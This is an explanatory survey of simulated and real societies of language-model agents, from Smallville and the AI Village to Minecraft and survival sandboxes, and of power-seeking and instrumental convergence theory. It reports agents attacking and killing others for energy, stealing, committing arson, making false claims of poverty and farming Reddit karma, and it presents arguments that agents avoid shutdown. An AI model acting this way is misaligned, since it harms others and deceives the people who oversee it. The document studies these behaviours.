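# Societies of language-model agents with open-ended goals, and what they accumulate

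## What an agent society is and what gathering beyond a goal means

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop, where it reads its situation, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Since 2023 researchers have run groups of these agents, at first for days in simulated towns and lately for more than a year on real computers with internet access. Theorists have argued since 2008 that capable agents would gather resources almost regardless of their goals. Researchers can now look for this behavior in the groups now running by checking whether agents collect money, accounts, contacts or influence beyond what their goals require.

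The model by itself cannot click a button or remember what happened yesterday. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies its prompt, tools and memory and carries out its actions. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes one cycle of this process in the AI Village, a long-running group of agents on real computers. A server sends the model a prompt containing its own notes, the latest events and some facts about its situation. The model replies in a set format that picks one tool from a menu, such as typing text, clicking at given coordinates or sending a message to the group. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and includes it in the next prompt.

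A prompt has a maximum length, so an agent that runs for weeks needs persistent memory, meaning text that it keeps from one session to the next. Village agents write this text themselves. After about 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to note whatever it wants to remember, a step called consolidation. The agent then starts afresh with its notes, and it tends to forget whatever they omit. Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes stops noting that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again, which is a reason to be careful about saying that an agent owns anything.

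To form a society, rather than just work side by side on separate tasks, agents need a shared space where one agent's actions change what another finds, a means of communication, and a history that outlasts any single session. The history can matter a good deal. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich's account of following the Village as an outside observer, describes how its agents hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village that presents the episode as formative. An ordinary chatbot's error would probably have ended with the conversation, but the group wrote this one down and passed it on.

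### From Smallville to the AI Village

The best-known early society of this kind was Smallville, a 2023 simulated town with 25 language-model inhabitants and no access to the outside world. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, pitched a less isolated society to Sage, the organisation behind the website AI Digest. According to *Season recap of the village* (AI Digest, 2025), he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal as it saw fit, and streaming the entire process. Sage started the Village on 1 April 2025 with four agents, which ran for about two hours a day and shared the goal of choosing a charity and raising as much money for it as they could. The Village has run every weekday since, with a new goal every one to three weeks, and according to Kozobarich it has grown to 27 agents running eight hours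 a day.

Kokotajlo was already considering accumulation in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), which he wrote after the agents' first 64 days to ask for more funding. He listed things the project might discover, including that agents with different long-term goals end up pursuing similar subgoals, something like the human drives for power, status, prestige and money, or that agents just become more erratic the longer they run. He attached a story in which the agents build an online following, use it to raise money, and spend the money on computing so that 12 of them can run continuously instead of four. A year later, they buy their own server rack.

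His wish list also included separate teams with different goals, one raising money for animal welfare, one raising money for global poverty, and one trying to make a giant pile of paperclips. This could be a decent test, because if all of them started collecting followers and cash, a shared goal could hardly be the reason. Sage has mostly given the whole Village the same goal, or parallel versions of it, so a resource that every agent gathers may only reflect their shared instructions.

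### Why anyone expects agents to gather resources

This expectation is older than language-model agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced systems unless their designers take care. The transcript of Omohundro's conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, since these would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming whoever had them before. The argument assumes only that the system has a goal and some ability to foresee consequences, not that it is greedy or malicious. In a later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro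 wrote a little more cautiously that most goals require resources and that more resources usually allow better outcomes.

Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its current name, instrumental convergence. He defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He also argues that sufficiently intelligent agents will nevertheless pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same means serve a wide range of ends. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

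Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into theorems. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives each state a score. A policy is a rule for acting in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it by averaging the best attainable score over many reward functions:

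POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the highest total reward the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

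The proof works by swapping rewards at a fork where the right-hand road contains a copy of everything on the left-hand road, plus something more. If a reward function makes left the better choice, exchanging the rewards of the matching states makes right the better choice. So among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour right as favour left. Shutdown is like a left-hand road with a single state and no way out. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run does better by avoiding shutdown.

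These results may not fully carry over to real agents. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments with certain symmetries, and they give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers do not choose goals that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that agents can observe only part of the situation in most real tasks, but they still expect the main conclusions to generalise. Their claim about resource accumulation is a conjecture, not a theorem, and it applies to agents that value the future almost as much as the present.

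In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that an agent may have no good reason to pursue a resource even if it would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow has no plans to become a billionaire because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth and might well fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources on the way, because that would delay the delivery.

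Gallow then tests the thesis formally by imagining a rational agent with randomly drawn desires and asking which choices those desires would favour. When the agent makes a single choice between two options, its desires are equally likely to favour either. With more options, or a series of decisions, its choices become biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards opening up further choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources. The bias towards further choices is also not a bias towards power or safety in any ordinary sense. For example, the agent might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if it survives, leads to the same offer again. On Gallow's model, it will often be more likely to pull the trigger, because more of its possible plans begin that way.

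The two models differ over what an agent can care about. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states of the environment, while Gallow also allows an agent to have desires about its own choices. An agent calculating the digits of pi might then prefer not to stop and collect anything. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the separate difficulty that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts can support the alarming conclusion.

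The theorem and Gallow's reply settle little about language-model agents. Both consider many possible goals without favoring any, whereas a person wrote a Village agent's goal and a company trained its model. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that desires are random, but notes that training for a task might well produce a desire to do that task, and ends by asking for empirical work on what AI systems want. The distinction between having and pursuing still applies to these agents. An agent may hold many useful things because it got them without effort, which is only weak evidence that it would make an effort to get more.

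### Telling excess from ordinary work

A resource is anything that expands what an agent can do later, such as money, accounts, access, computing power, contacts, an audience, or influence over other agents. Excess accumulation means gathering or keeping more resources than the assigned goal requires.

Excess counts as accumulation only when somebody can do something with it, and much of the excess in these societies does not meet that condition. Kozobarich describes agents brainstorming uses for a tool that let them ask humans to do physical tasks. In five minutes they expanded a scavenger hunt into a worldwide scheme of buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. The plan was far larger than anything the agents could use, and it gave them no new capacity to act. The same is true of the onboarding guides they write but never show to newcomers.

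The word "requires" in the definition is hard to apply to open-ended goals. A chess tournament ends, and one can say roughly what it takes to hold one, but an open-ended goal has no fixed method and often no end point. For an agent told to raise as much money as possible, no sum is too much, though it could still collect other things that don't add to the total, such as control over its colleagues' accounts. Any measure of excess therefore needs some estimate of what an agent doing the job well would have needed.

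An agent's gathering can be instrumental, meaning that it serves a goal, or intrinsic, meaning that the agent gathers for its own sake, even when no goal calls for it. Suppose a neighbour agrees to organise a street party and collects phone numbers from the whole street. This collecting is instrumental because the neighbour wants the numbers for the party. If the neighbour carries on through the surrounding streets after the party, with no other event in view, the collecting starts to look intrinsic. But a neighbour who merely keeps the old list may be expecting another party next summer, or may never have got round to throwing it away. Village agents are in a similar position because their notes carry over from one goal to the next, and an account that is useless this week may be useful the week after.

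Behaviour alone will seldom prove an intrinsic drive. Four questions help to narrow down the explanations in any particular case.

1. Did the goal call for the resource? A Twitter following helps a charity drive and does very little for a chess tournament. Where the goal plainly needs the resource, gathering it is just doing the job.
2. Did the agent seek the resource or receive it? Village staff set up every new agent with Google and GitHub accounts, so having those reveals nothing about the agent's tendencies. Some agents have gone on to join Substack or the merchandise service Printful, which took a step of their own.
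3. Did the agent keep the resource after the goal ended? Continued use is better evidence than mere survival. An account that has vanished from the agent's notes may stay open for years on some company's server.
4. Did the agent give up anything to get it? The price might be time, money, progress on the assigned goal or compliance with a rule. Gallow's billionaire is the reason for asking: a resource that costs nothing shows little, while an agent that neglects its goal to obtain one has shown a good deal.

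The first charity drive offers a small example. According to the *Season recap of the village*, OpenAI's model o1 became the group's ambassador to the discussion site Reddit and began collecting comment karma, the score users earn when others like their comments, so that it could later post in the relevant forums. The goal called for publicity, and o1 sought the karma itself and spent working time on it. Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before the plan produced any results, so nobody can know whether o1 would have kept collecting after the drive. Up to the suspension, this was instrumental gathering of the kind Omohundro's argument predicts, with no sign of excess. It would have looked excessive if o1 had kept farming karma after the fundraising ended, or had ignored willing donors in order to do it.

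## Smallville: how 25 simulated townspeople remembered, planned and met

Smallville is a video-game town in the style of The Sims, with houses, a café, a bar, a park, a school, a college dormitory and a few shops. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 characters in it, ran them all on the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, and left them to interact for two game days. They wanted behaviour that a human observer would find believable, for use in games and social science, and did not set out to study power or wealth. The town is still a good first case for studying what agents accumulate, because its history is short and the researchers could trace news an agent had heard to the conversation it came from.

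The townspeople have no common task. Each character begins as a paragraph of plain English describing an occupation, a temperament and some relationships. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, loves to help people, lives with a wife who teaches at the college and a son who studies music, and thinks well of his neighbor Sam Moore. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories, so some characters are friends before they first meet in the simulation. The researchers also gave a few characters specific plans and feelings. Isabella Rodriguez, who owns Hobbs Cafe, intends to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. Sam is running for mayor, and Maria Lopez has a crush on Klaus Mueller, another student.

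At every step of the game, the model writes a sentence about what a character is doing, such as making espresso for a customer. The software walks the character to a suitable spot, switches the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee", and adds the scene to the memories of any characters close enough to see it. When Park and colleagues write that an agent goes somewhere or invites someone, they are using shorthand, as one might for a Disney character, and not claiming that the agent has human-like agency. The descriptions below use the same shorthand.

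### The memory stream

An agent's experiences go into a memory stream, a growing list of short sentences in plain English. Each entry records when it was created and when the agent last used it. The most basic entries are observations of what the agent did or saw: Isabella is setting out the pastries, Maria is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, the refrigerator is empty.

The list soon outgrows the prompt, and a summary of the whole list makes a poor substitute. Working from such a summary, the model answered a question about Isabella's current passions with vague remarks about collaborations and a clean café. The software therefore scores every memory against the present situation and fills the available space in the prompt with the highest scorers. Park and colleagues build the score from three quantities:

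- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the memory enters the stream. Brushing one's teeth belongs at the bottom of the scale and a break-up at the top. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The model converts both texts into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the software computes the cosine of the angle between them.

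These quantities run on different scales, so the software stretches each one until the lowest memory has 0 and the highest has 1. It then adds them up:

score = α_recency × recency + α_importance × importance + α_relevance × relevance

The three αs are weights, and the researchers set all of them to 1.

Suppose Maria asks Klaus what he is doing on Valentine's evening, and his prompt has room for only one of three memories. The numbers below are hypothetical. Each cell gives the raw value, then the stretched value after the arrow.

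| Klaus's memory | Hours since last retrieved → recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He ate breakfast | 1 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Isabella invited him to her party | 25 → 0.00 | 7 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 1.00 | 1.75 |
| A professor criticised his draft | 11 → 0.57 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.25 → 0.10 | 1.67 |

The invitation's score is only just high enough for it to be retrieved. If the model had rated its importance at 6 instead of 7, it would have scored 1.63, and Klaus would have answered with his professor in mind, as though he hadn't been invited. Retrieval failed in roughly this way in the town. Rajiv Patel told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard that Sam was running. Tom Moreno remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but he wasn't sure whether there was a party.

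The formula also makes acquaintances who come up often easier to recall, because the clock restarts each time an agent retrieves a memory. Memories of someone who never comes up fall behind newer entries. The decay is slow, with a memory keeping about 89% of its recency after a full day, but the stretching magnifies small gaps. Klaus's invitation, for example, has a raw recency of 0.88 and ends up with zero. These older memories stay in the stream, whereas an AI Village agent keeps only its notes.

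### Reflecting, planning and reacting

An agent that has only observations to draw on has trouble drawing general conclusions from its experiences. Park and colleagues give the example of a user asking Klaus which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with. Klaus, using only his observations, picks Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he sees constantly but only in passing.

The remedy is a second kind of memory, the reflection. The software adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the total exceeds 150. In practice, agents reflected two or three times a day. The model reads the agent's 100 most recent memories and proposes three questions that those memories could answer, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The software retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws up to five conclusions from them, citing the memories that support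 each one. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The software adds the conclusions to the stream, where it can retrieve them like any other memory for prompts and later reflections. Given these conclusions, Klaus chooses Maria, who also works hard at her research.

Plans keep an agent consistent through the day. A model that chooses the most plausible action at each moment will send Klaus to lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. So the software gives the model a summary of the character and of the previous day, and the model outlines the new day in five to eight parts. It then divides these into hour-long blocks, and the blocks into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The software also stores the plan in the memory stream.

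Agents can depart from their plans. At each step, the software gives the model what the agent has just perceived, and the model's output determines whether the agent carries on or reacts. In one case, John comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The software looks up what John knows about Eddy, including that Eddy is composing a piece for class and likes to walk while he thinks. The model outputs that John might ask about the music, and it rewrites his plan from that moment on. It writes John's opening line using John's memories, then Eddy's reply using Eddy's, and alternates until one of them ends the conversation. Both then remember the exchange and can draw on it when talking to others.

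### Which parts made the agents believable

Park and colleagues tested the architecture separately from the town's social life by interviewing agents at the end of a two-day simulation. They asked 25 questions about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises and reflection. Some were simple ("What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?"), and others needed judgement, such as what to buy an acquaintance for a birthday.

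Four versions of each agent answered the questions: one with the full architecture, one without reflections, one without reflections or plans, and one with no access to the memory stream. Removing parts to see what each contributes is called an ablation study. For a human comparison, the researchers recruited a crowdworker for each agent, who watched a replay of its life, inspected its memories and answered in its voice. Another 100 people then each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked the five sets of answers by believability, using one question from each category.

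The researchers converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, a generalisation of the Elo chess rating system. A higher rating means that a version tended to rank above the others.

| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory stream | 21.21 |

Each removal made the agents less believable. Every difference between two versions was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents without a memory stream.

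The agents' win over humans is less impressive than it looks, because the crowdworkers were answering for strangers after watching a recording, and the researchers had to replace four of the 25 sets of answers for poor quality. Park and colleagues present this group as a check on basic competence, not as the best that people could do. The ablations probably understate the value of the missing parts, because the reduced versions answered questions about a life that the full version had led. An agent that had lacked reflections or plans since the first morning would have made different choices and might have had less to remember.

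Some of the agents' answers show how memory affects relationships. Without her memory stream, Abigail Chen denied knowing Rajiv, but with it she described his enthusiasm for poetry and art. Maria had talked with Wolfgang many times, yet she had no idea what he might like for his birthday until she had access to reflections, when she suggested books on mathematical music composition. An agent can use a contact as a resource only if it can recall who the person is and what they care about, and in Smallville the memory stream supplied both.

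### How news and acquaintance spread

At the start, only Isabella knew about the party and only Sam knew about his candidacy. At the end of the two days, Park and colleagues asked all 25 agents whether they knew about the party and who was running for mayor. When an agent knew, the researchers searched its memory stream for the conversation in which it had found out. Thirteen agents (52%) knew about the party and eight (32%) knew about the candidacy, and none had made it up.

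The researchers also asked each agent, at the start and again at the end, whether it knew of each of the others. Two agents counted as acquainted if each knew of the other. The density of the resulting network is the share of all possible pairs that are acquainted:

density = 2 × |E| / (|V| × (|V| − 1))

Here |E| is the number of acquainted pairs and |V| is the number of agents. Twenty-five agents can form 300 pairs, so the rise in density from 0.167 to 0.74 means that acquainted pairs increased from about 50 to about 222. The measure is generous because it counts two agents who once said hello in the park the same as a married couple.

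Agents seldom claimed to know someone they didn't. Of 453 answers about other agents, six (1.3%) were hallucinations. The agents were less reliable about details. Isabella correctly reported that Sam was running for office, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, apparently confusing him with the 18th-century economist.

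Isabella invited friends and customers to the party as she ran into them, and spent the afternoon before decorating the café with Maria, who asked Klaus to come as her date. Of the 12 agents who had heard about the party from Isabella or from others, five came. Three of the seven who stayed away cited other commitments, such as Rajiv's upcoming art show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

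Park and colleagues report this social experiment from a single run, so it is unclear how much of the result was luck. In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) adapted the town for a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, and simulated the same two days three times. Shortly before the party began, 13, 12 and 13 agents knew about it, and 8, 6 and 8 attended. About as many agents knew about the party as in the original run, but more attended. The higher attendance has several possible causes, because the researchers changed the software as well as the model. For example, they had the model reason step by step before almost every decision, and they replaced its yes-or-no choice about starting a conversation with a probability.

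Spreading the news may not have required much intelligence. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaced the agents with two simple rules, which set the chance that an informed agent tells an acquaintance about the party and the chance that it attends. Itkin fitted these rules to decisions by another model, DeepSeek, and ran them on an assumed network in which each of 25 agents had about six acquaintances. On average, the news reached 11.4 agents and 4.5 attended, close to the original 13 and five. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, the news reached all 25.

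The match is loose because Itkin did not have Smallville's actual network. The news reached about seven agents when each had four acquaintances, and about 19 when each had ten. But the match does suggest that who knows whom explains much of how far an invitation spreads, even if no agent is unusually good at publicity or wants influence. Some of these acquaintances were already in the agents' biographies. In the relationship map that Choi and colleagues publish for their version, Isabella knows nine of the other 24 characters on the first morning.

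It is hard to say whether 52% in two days is fast or slow, because Park and colleagues had no human town to compare with Smallville. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of simulations of this kind, found that eight of 29 papers tested how something spreads through a network, often by comparing it with human behaviour.

### What the townspeople accumulated

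Smallville's agents had little property to accumulate. The game server tracked each agent's location, its current action and the object it was using, but Park and colleagues describe no money, wages or personal inventory. The agents did accumulate acquaintances and shared news from one day to the next. Later simulations gave agents property to own and trade.

Knowing other agents was useful in Smallville. Isabella had acquaintances to invite to her party and a close friend to help her decorate. These relationships depended on memory, because two agents counted as acquainted only if each could recall the other. Park and colleagues did not run a whole town of agents without memory streams, but such agents could hardly have formed this network. Sam met Latoya Williams by chance in the park, where she told him about a photography project. Because he remembered her and the conversation, he could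 ask how the project was going when they next met.

Almost none of this growth in acquaintances required an agent to want contacts. Agents who came within sight of each other sometimes stopped to talk, and a short conversation could be enough to make them acquainted. The memory stream keeps everything, so agents didn't have to decide to keep a contact, and a lasting contact is not evidence that they wanted it. Most of the agents had no goal to measure their acquaintances against, so no one can say how many would have been too many.

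Isabella and Sam come closer to deliberate accumulation, but the researchers gave them their reasons for it. Isabella needed guests for her party, and the afternoon she spent on decorations went into the party itself. Sam needed supporters to become mayor, so he told people he was running. Park and colleagues do not report an election, so Sam never had an office to use or try to keep. Users could also very easily give an agent political ambitions by speaking as its "inner voice", which made the agent more likely to treat the words as a directive. When a user told John in this way that he was going to run against Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

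Joon Sung Park puts more weight on what the agents did for themselves. In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he says that the team designed nothing at the level of the society, and compares the result to a domino effect. That fairly describes the invitations and the decorating, which nobody scripted. But the agents were finding means to an end that the researchers had given them, so their gathering was instrumental.

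Other agents suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to Isabella's party, and she rarely refused, although neither idea fitted her character. Over time, her own interests shifted towards theirs, and she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. This doesn't look much like a drive for power. Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals among the things that intelligent agents should tend to do, and Isabella did this poorly. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the agents polite and overly cooperative.

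News could also override the planted goal. In another three runs, Choi and colleagues had the agents read an article about a swine flu epidemic before going to bed on 13 February. Isabella postponed the party in two of the runs, and in the third she held it and one guest came. The town averaged about 74 conversations on the 14th, compared with about 143 in the runs without the article. An average of 10.67 agents still knew about the party, but most of them stayed away, and in interviews they cited the flu. After a similar article about diabetes, which is not contagious, seven guests came.

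An agent that valued company for its own sake might have been harder to deter, but the experiment is a weak test of that because the prompt steered the agents towards caution. It included a statement that the news reminded the character of neighbours who had seemed unwell, and an instruction to consider how the article might affect the character's social interactions and daily activities.

None of this rules out a drive for power in language-model agents. The original run lasted only two game days, partly because it cost thousands of dollars and took several days to compute, and it used a model far weaker than today's. Even if a character had schemed to take over Hobbs Cafe, the behavior would have been hard to interpret, because the model was supposed to play a believable person and many such people in its training text are ambitious. Better evidence would have to come from agents that could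 take something valuable without a script giving them a reason to do so.

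## Simulated societies in which agents can own and trade

Scarce goods change a simulated society because one agent's gain can be another's loss. An agent that gives away food, fuel or money has less left, whereas Isabella in Smallville still knew about her party after telling a customer about it. An agent that wants more of these goods may have to work, trade, beg or steal. Researchers can count what each agent holds and compare it with what it needs.

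Researchers built simulated societies with ownership and trade long before language models. The best known is Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell published in 1996. Its agents live on a grid where sugar grows. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) explains that they move to optimise a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is for them. They gather sugar because a programmer wrote the formula to reward it. Language-model agents have no such formula, so researchers can see what they gather without one.

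The rules of a simulated world can give agents a reason to collect goods. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), 100 language-model agents need both sugar and spice, and they die if they run out of either. Half burn sugar quickly and the other half burn spice quickly, so they have to trade, but an agent that has agreed to a swap can still break its promise. An agent that collects sugar in this world may only be trying to stay alive. Interpreting any of these studies requires knowing what the prompt and the rules specified about survival and wealth.

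### Project Sid: jobs and taxes in Minecraft

The company Altera ran its agents in Minecraft, a game in which players mine, farm and craft items from what they find. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with up to 500 agents. Altera also tried more than 1,000 at once, but this overloaded the server, and some agents stopped responding at times. Each agent had ten modules running in parallel, for tasks such as remembering, talking and choosing goals. A central controller made the main decisions, so that an agent's words would match its actions.

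In the first experiments, researchers asked agents to gather items and used the number of different kinds as a measure of skill. Twenty-five agents started with nothing and too far apart to meet, with instructions to explore. After 30 minutes they had an average of 17 kinds each. In a four-hour run, 49 agents together found about 320 kinds, roughly a third of all those in the game.

Jobs came closer to arising without instructions. Thirty agents with identical personalities lived in a village and shared the goal of surviving with their "fellow players" and creating an efficient community. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the software showed each agent a summary of what the others were doing and prompted it to keep or change its subgoal. Within 20 minutes the village had farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths, and most agents stuck to their roles. When the researchers removed the module that tracked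 other agents, the roles became similar and did not last. The designers still set the overall purpose. A village with the goal of a military society produced scouts and strategists, and one with an artistic goal produced curators and collectors.

The researchers built in much more of the tax system. They wrote a constitution with a 20% tax and told agents when to put items in a community chest. The town had 25 taxpayers, three "influencers" told to argue for higher or lower taxes, and an election manager to draft amendments and count votes. The taxpayers deposited about 20% of their belongings, although the town had no police. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the agents voted for a lower rate and average payments fell to 9%. When the researchers kept the constitution fixed regardless of what the agents asked for, payments stayed the same.

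An agent determined to keep its property could have ignored the tax, so these agents seem more inclined to obey rules than to accumulate property. The influencers gained sway over other agents, as did 20 "priests" who spread a parody religion in the 500-agent run, but both groups were following their character descriptions. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lack robust innate drives, including a drive to survive.

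### Energy, attacks and a treasure behind poison

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests whether agents try to survive without being told to. It uses a version of Sugarscape on a 30 × 30 grid, with energy in place of sugar. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, and it dies when it runs out. Stepping onto an energy source gives it 50 units and uses up the source, but new sources appear over time. An agent can also give energy to a neighbour, use 150 units to produce an offspring, or attack another agent, killing it and taking its energy.

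The standard prompt set no goal and did not mention wealth. But it stated that agents without energy die, and that an agent could "attack and kill" others to get their energy.

When energy was plentiful, some agents gathered far more than they needed. In tests with a single agent, GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units over 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. Agents could not yet use energy to produce offspring, so the surplus could only help keep them alive. This is weak evidence of a drive to accumulate, because the prompt gave no end date, which makes a reserve sensible, and an agent alone on the grid had little to do except walk from one energy source to the next.

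In a world with a limit of 60 agents, those running on GPT-4.1-mini settled in the rich patches once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce. Those running on GPT-4o kept exploring, shared often and attacked occasionally. In a separate run with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced soon after they had enough energy, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first.

Masumori and Ikegami then removed the energy sources. They placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each, so that both would soon die unless one took or received the other's energy. They repeated the test with a sentence added to the prompt to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

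In the treasure test, the prompt told a single agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version, but in the other the agent had to cross a poison area, and the prompt warned that it would "die soon" if it stepped on poison. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked, shared, or followed the instruction to collect the treasure.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked ("game") | Shared | Shared ("game") | Complied (safe) | Complied (poison) |
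|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that large-scale training on human text gives models survival habits, and that larger models are more aggressive. The second claim does not fit their results well, since neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 ever attacked. The samples also seem small, because every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which is consistent with six trials per condition. GPT-4o's 83% would then be five attacks in six trials.

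The treasure test bears more directly on whether survival can override an assigned goal. Compliance fell to 33% in four models when the route was poisonous, and three of them had always complied when it was safe. But an agent might reasonably have taken the warning to mean that it would die before reaching the treasure, so going north would achieve nothing. The models that always complied advanced only 6.7 cells on average on the poisonous route, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one, so the poison may well have killed them on the way. Refusing to go therefore doesn't show that an agent values survival for its own sake.

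Agents can also take too much by mistake. In GovSim, an earlier simulation, agents share a resource such as a fishery that collapses if they harvest too much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models kept the resource from collapsing, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a version of GovSim in which agents write their own rules and can expel members. The agents were much less willing to expel anyone when the group had resources saved up.

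### Emergence World: credits, theft and false pleas of poverty

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in five identical towns where agents had to earn a living. Each town had ten agents and ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The researchers chose the models for their low cost, so none was its company's flagship.

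Each agent starts with three ComputeCredits, the town's currency, and an energy level that constantly falls. Recharging costs credits. Agents earn more by presenting their achievements to their peers, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away, or steal all of a nearby agent's credits, up to ten.

The prompt named nearly everything the study might otherwise have discovered. It included a warning in capital letters that agents would die at zero energy, and instructions for stealing, which it described as illegal and risky. It also gave agents a need for "influence", which they could satisfy by writing blogs or by asserting "social dominance" through punches and kisses, though it described violence as a crime. Some roles also prescribed strategies. Flora, the resource strategist, was told to control the flow of credits and use her own to build loyalty or destabilise rivals.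 Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was told to turn information into leverage and take what he could.

The towns still diverged sharply. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality in credits, from 0 when everyone has the same number to 1 when one agent has them all. A false plea is a claim to have no credits that the researchers found to be untrue when they checked the town's ledger.

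| Town | Alive after 15 days | Gini coefficient | Credits given per agent per day | Verified false pleas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 0.51 | 1.40 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.59 | 4.44 | 7 |
| Grok | 0 | – | – | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The Claude agents committed no crimes. The Grok agents committed about 180 and were all dead within four days, which *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) also reports. *AI社会实验* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports 683 crimes in the Gemini town. That figure may be too high, since the article gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while Akkil and colleagues report 237 for the same town.

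Most of this crime brought the criminals nothing they could keep. Of the 237 offences in the mixed town, 158 were punches or threats, 55 were arson and only 24 were thefts. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the offences. Kade, a Claude agent, stole from Flora twice after she burned down his home, and these thefts look more like revenge than greed.

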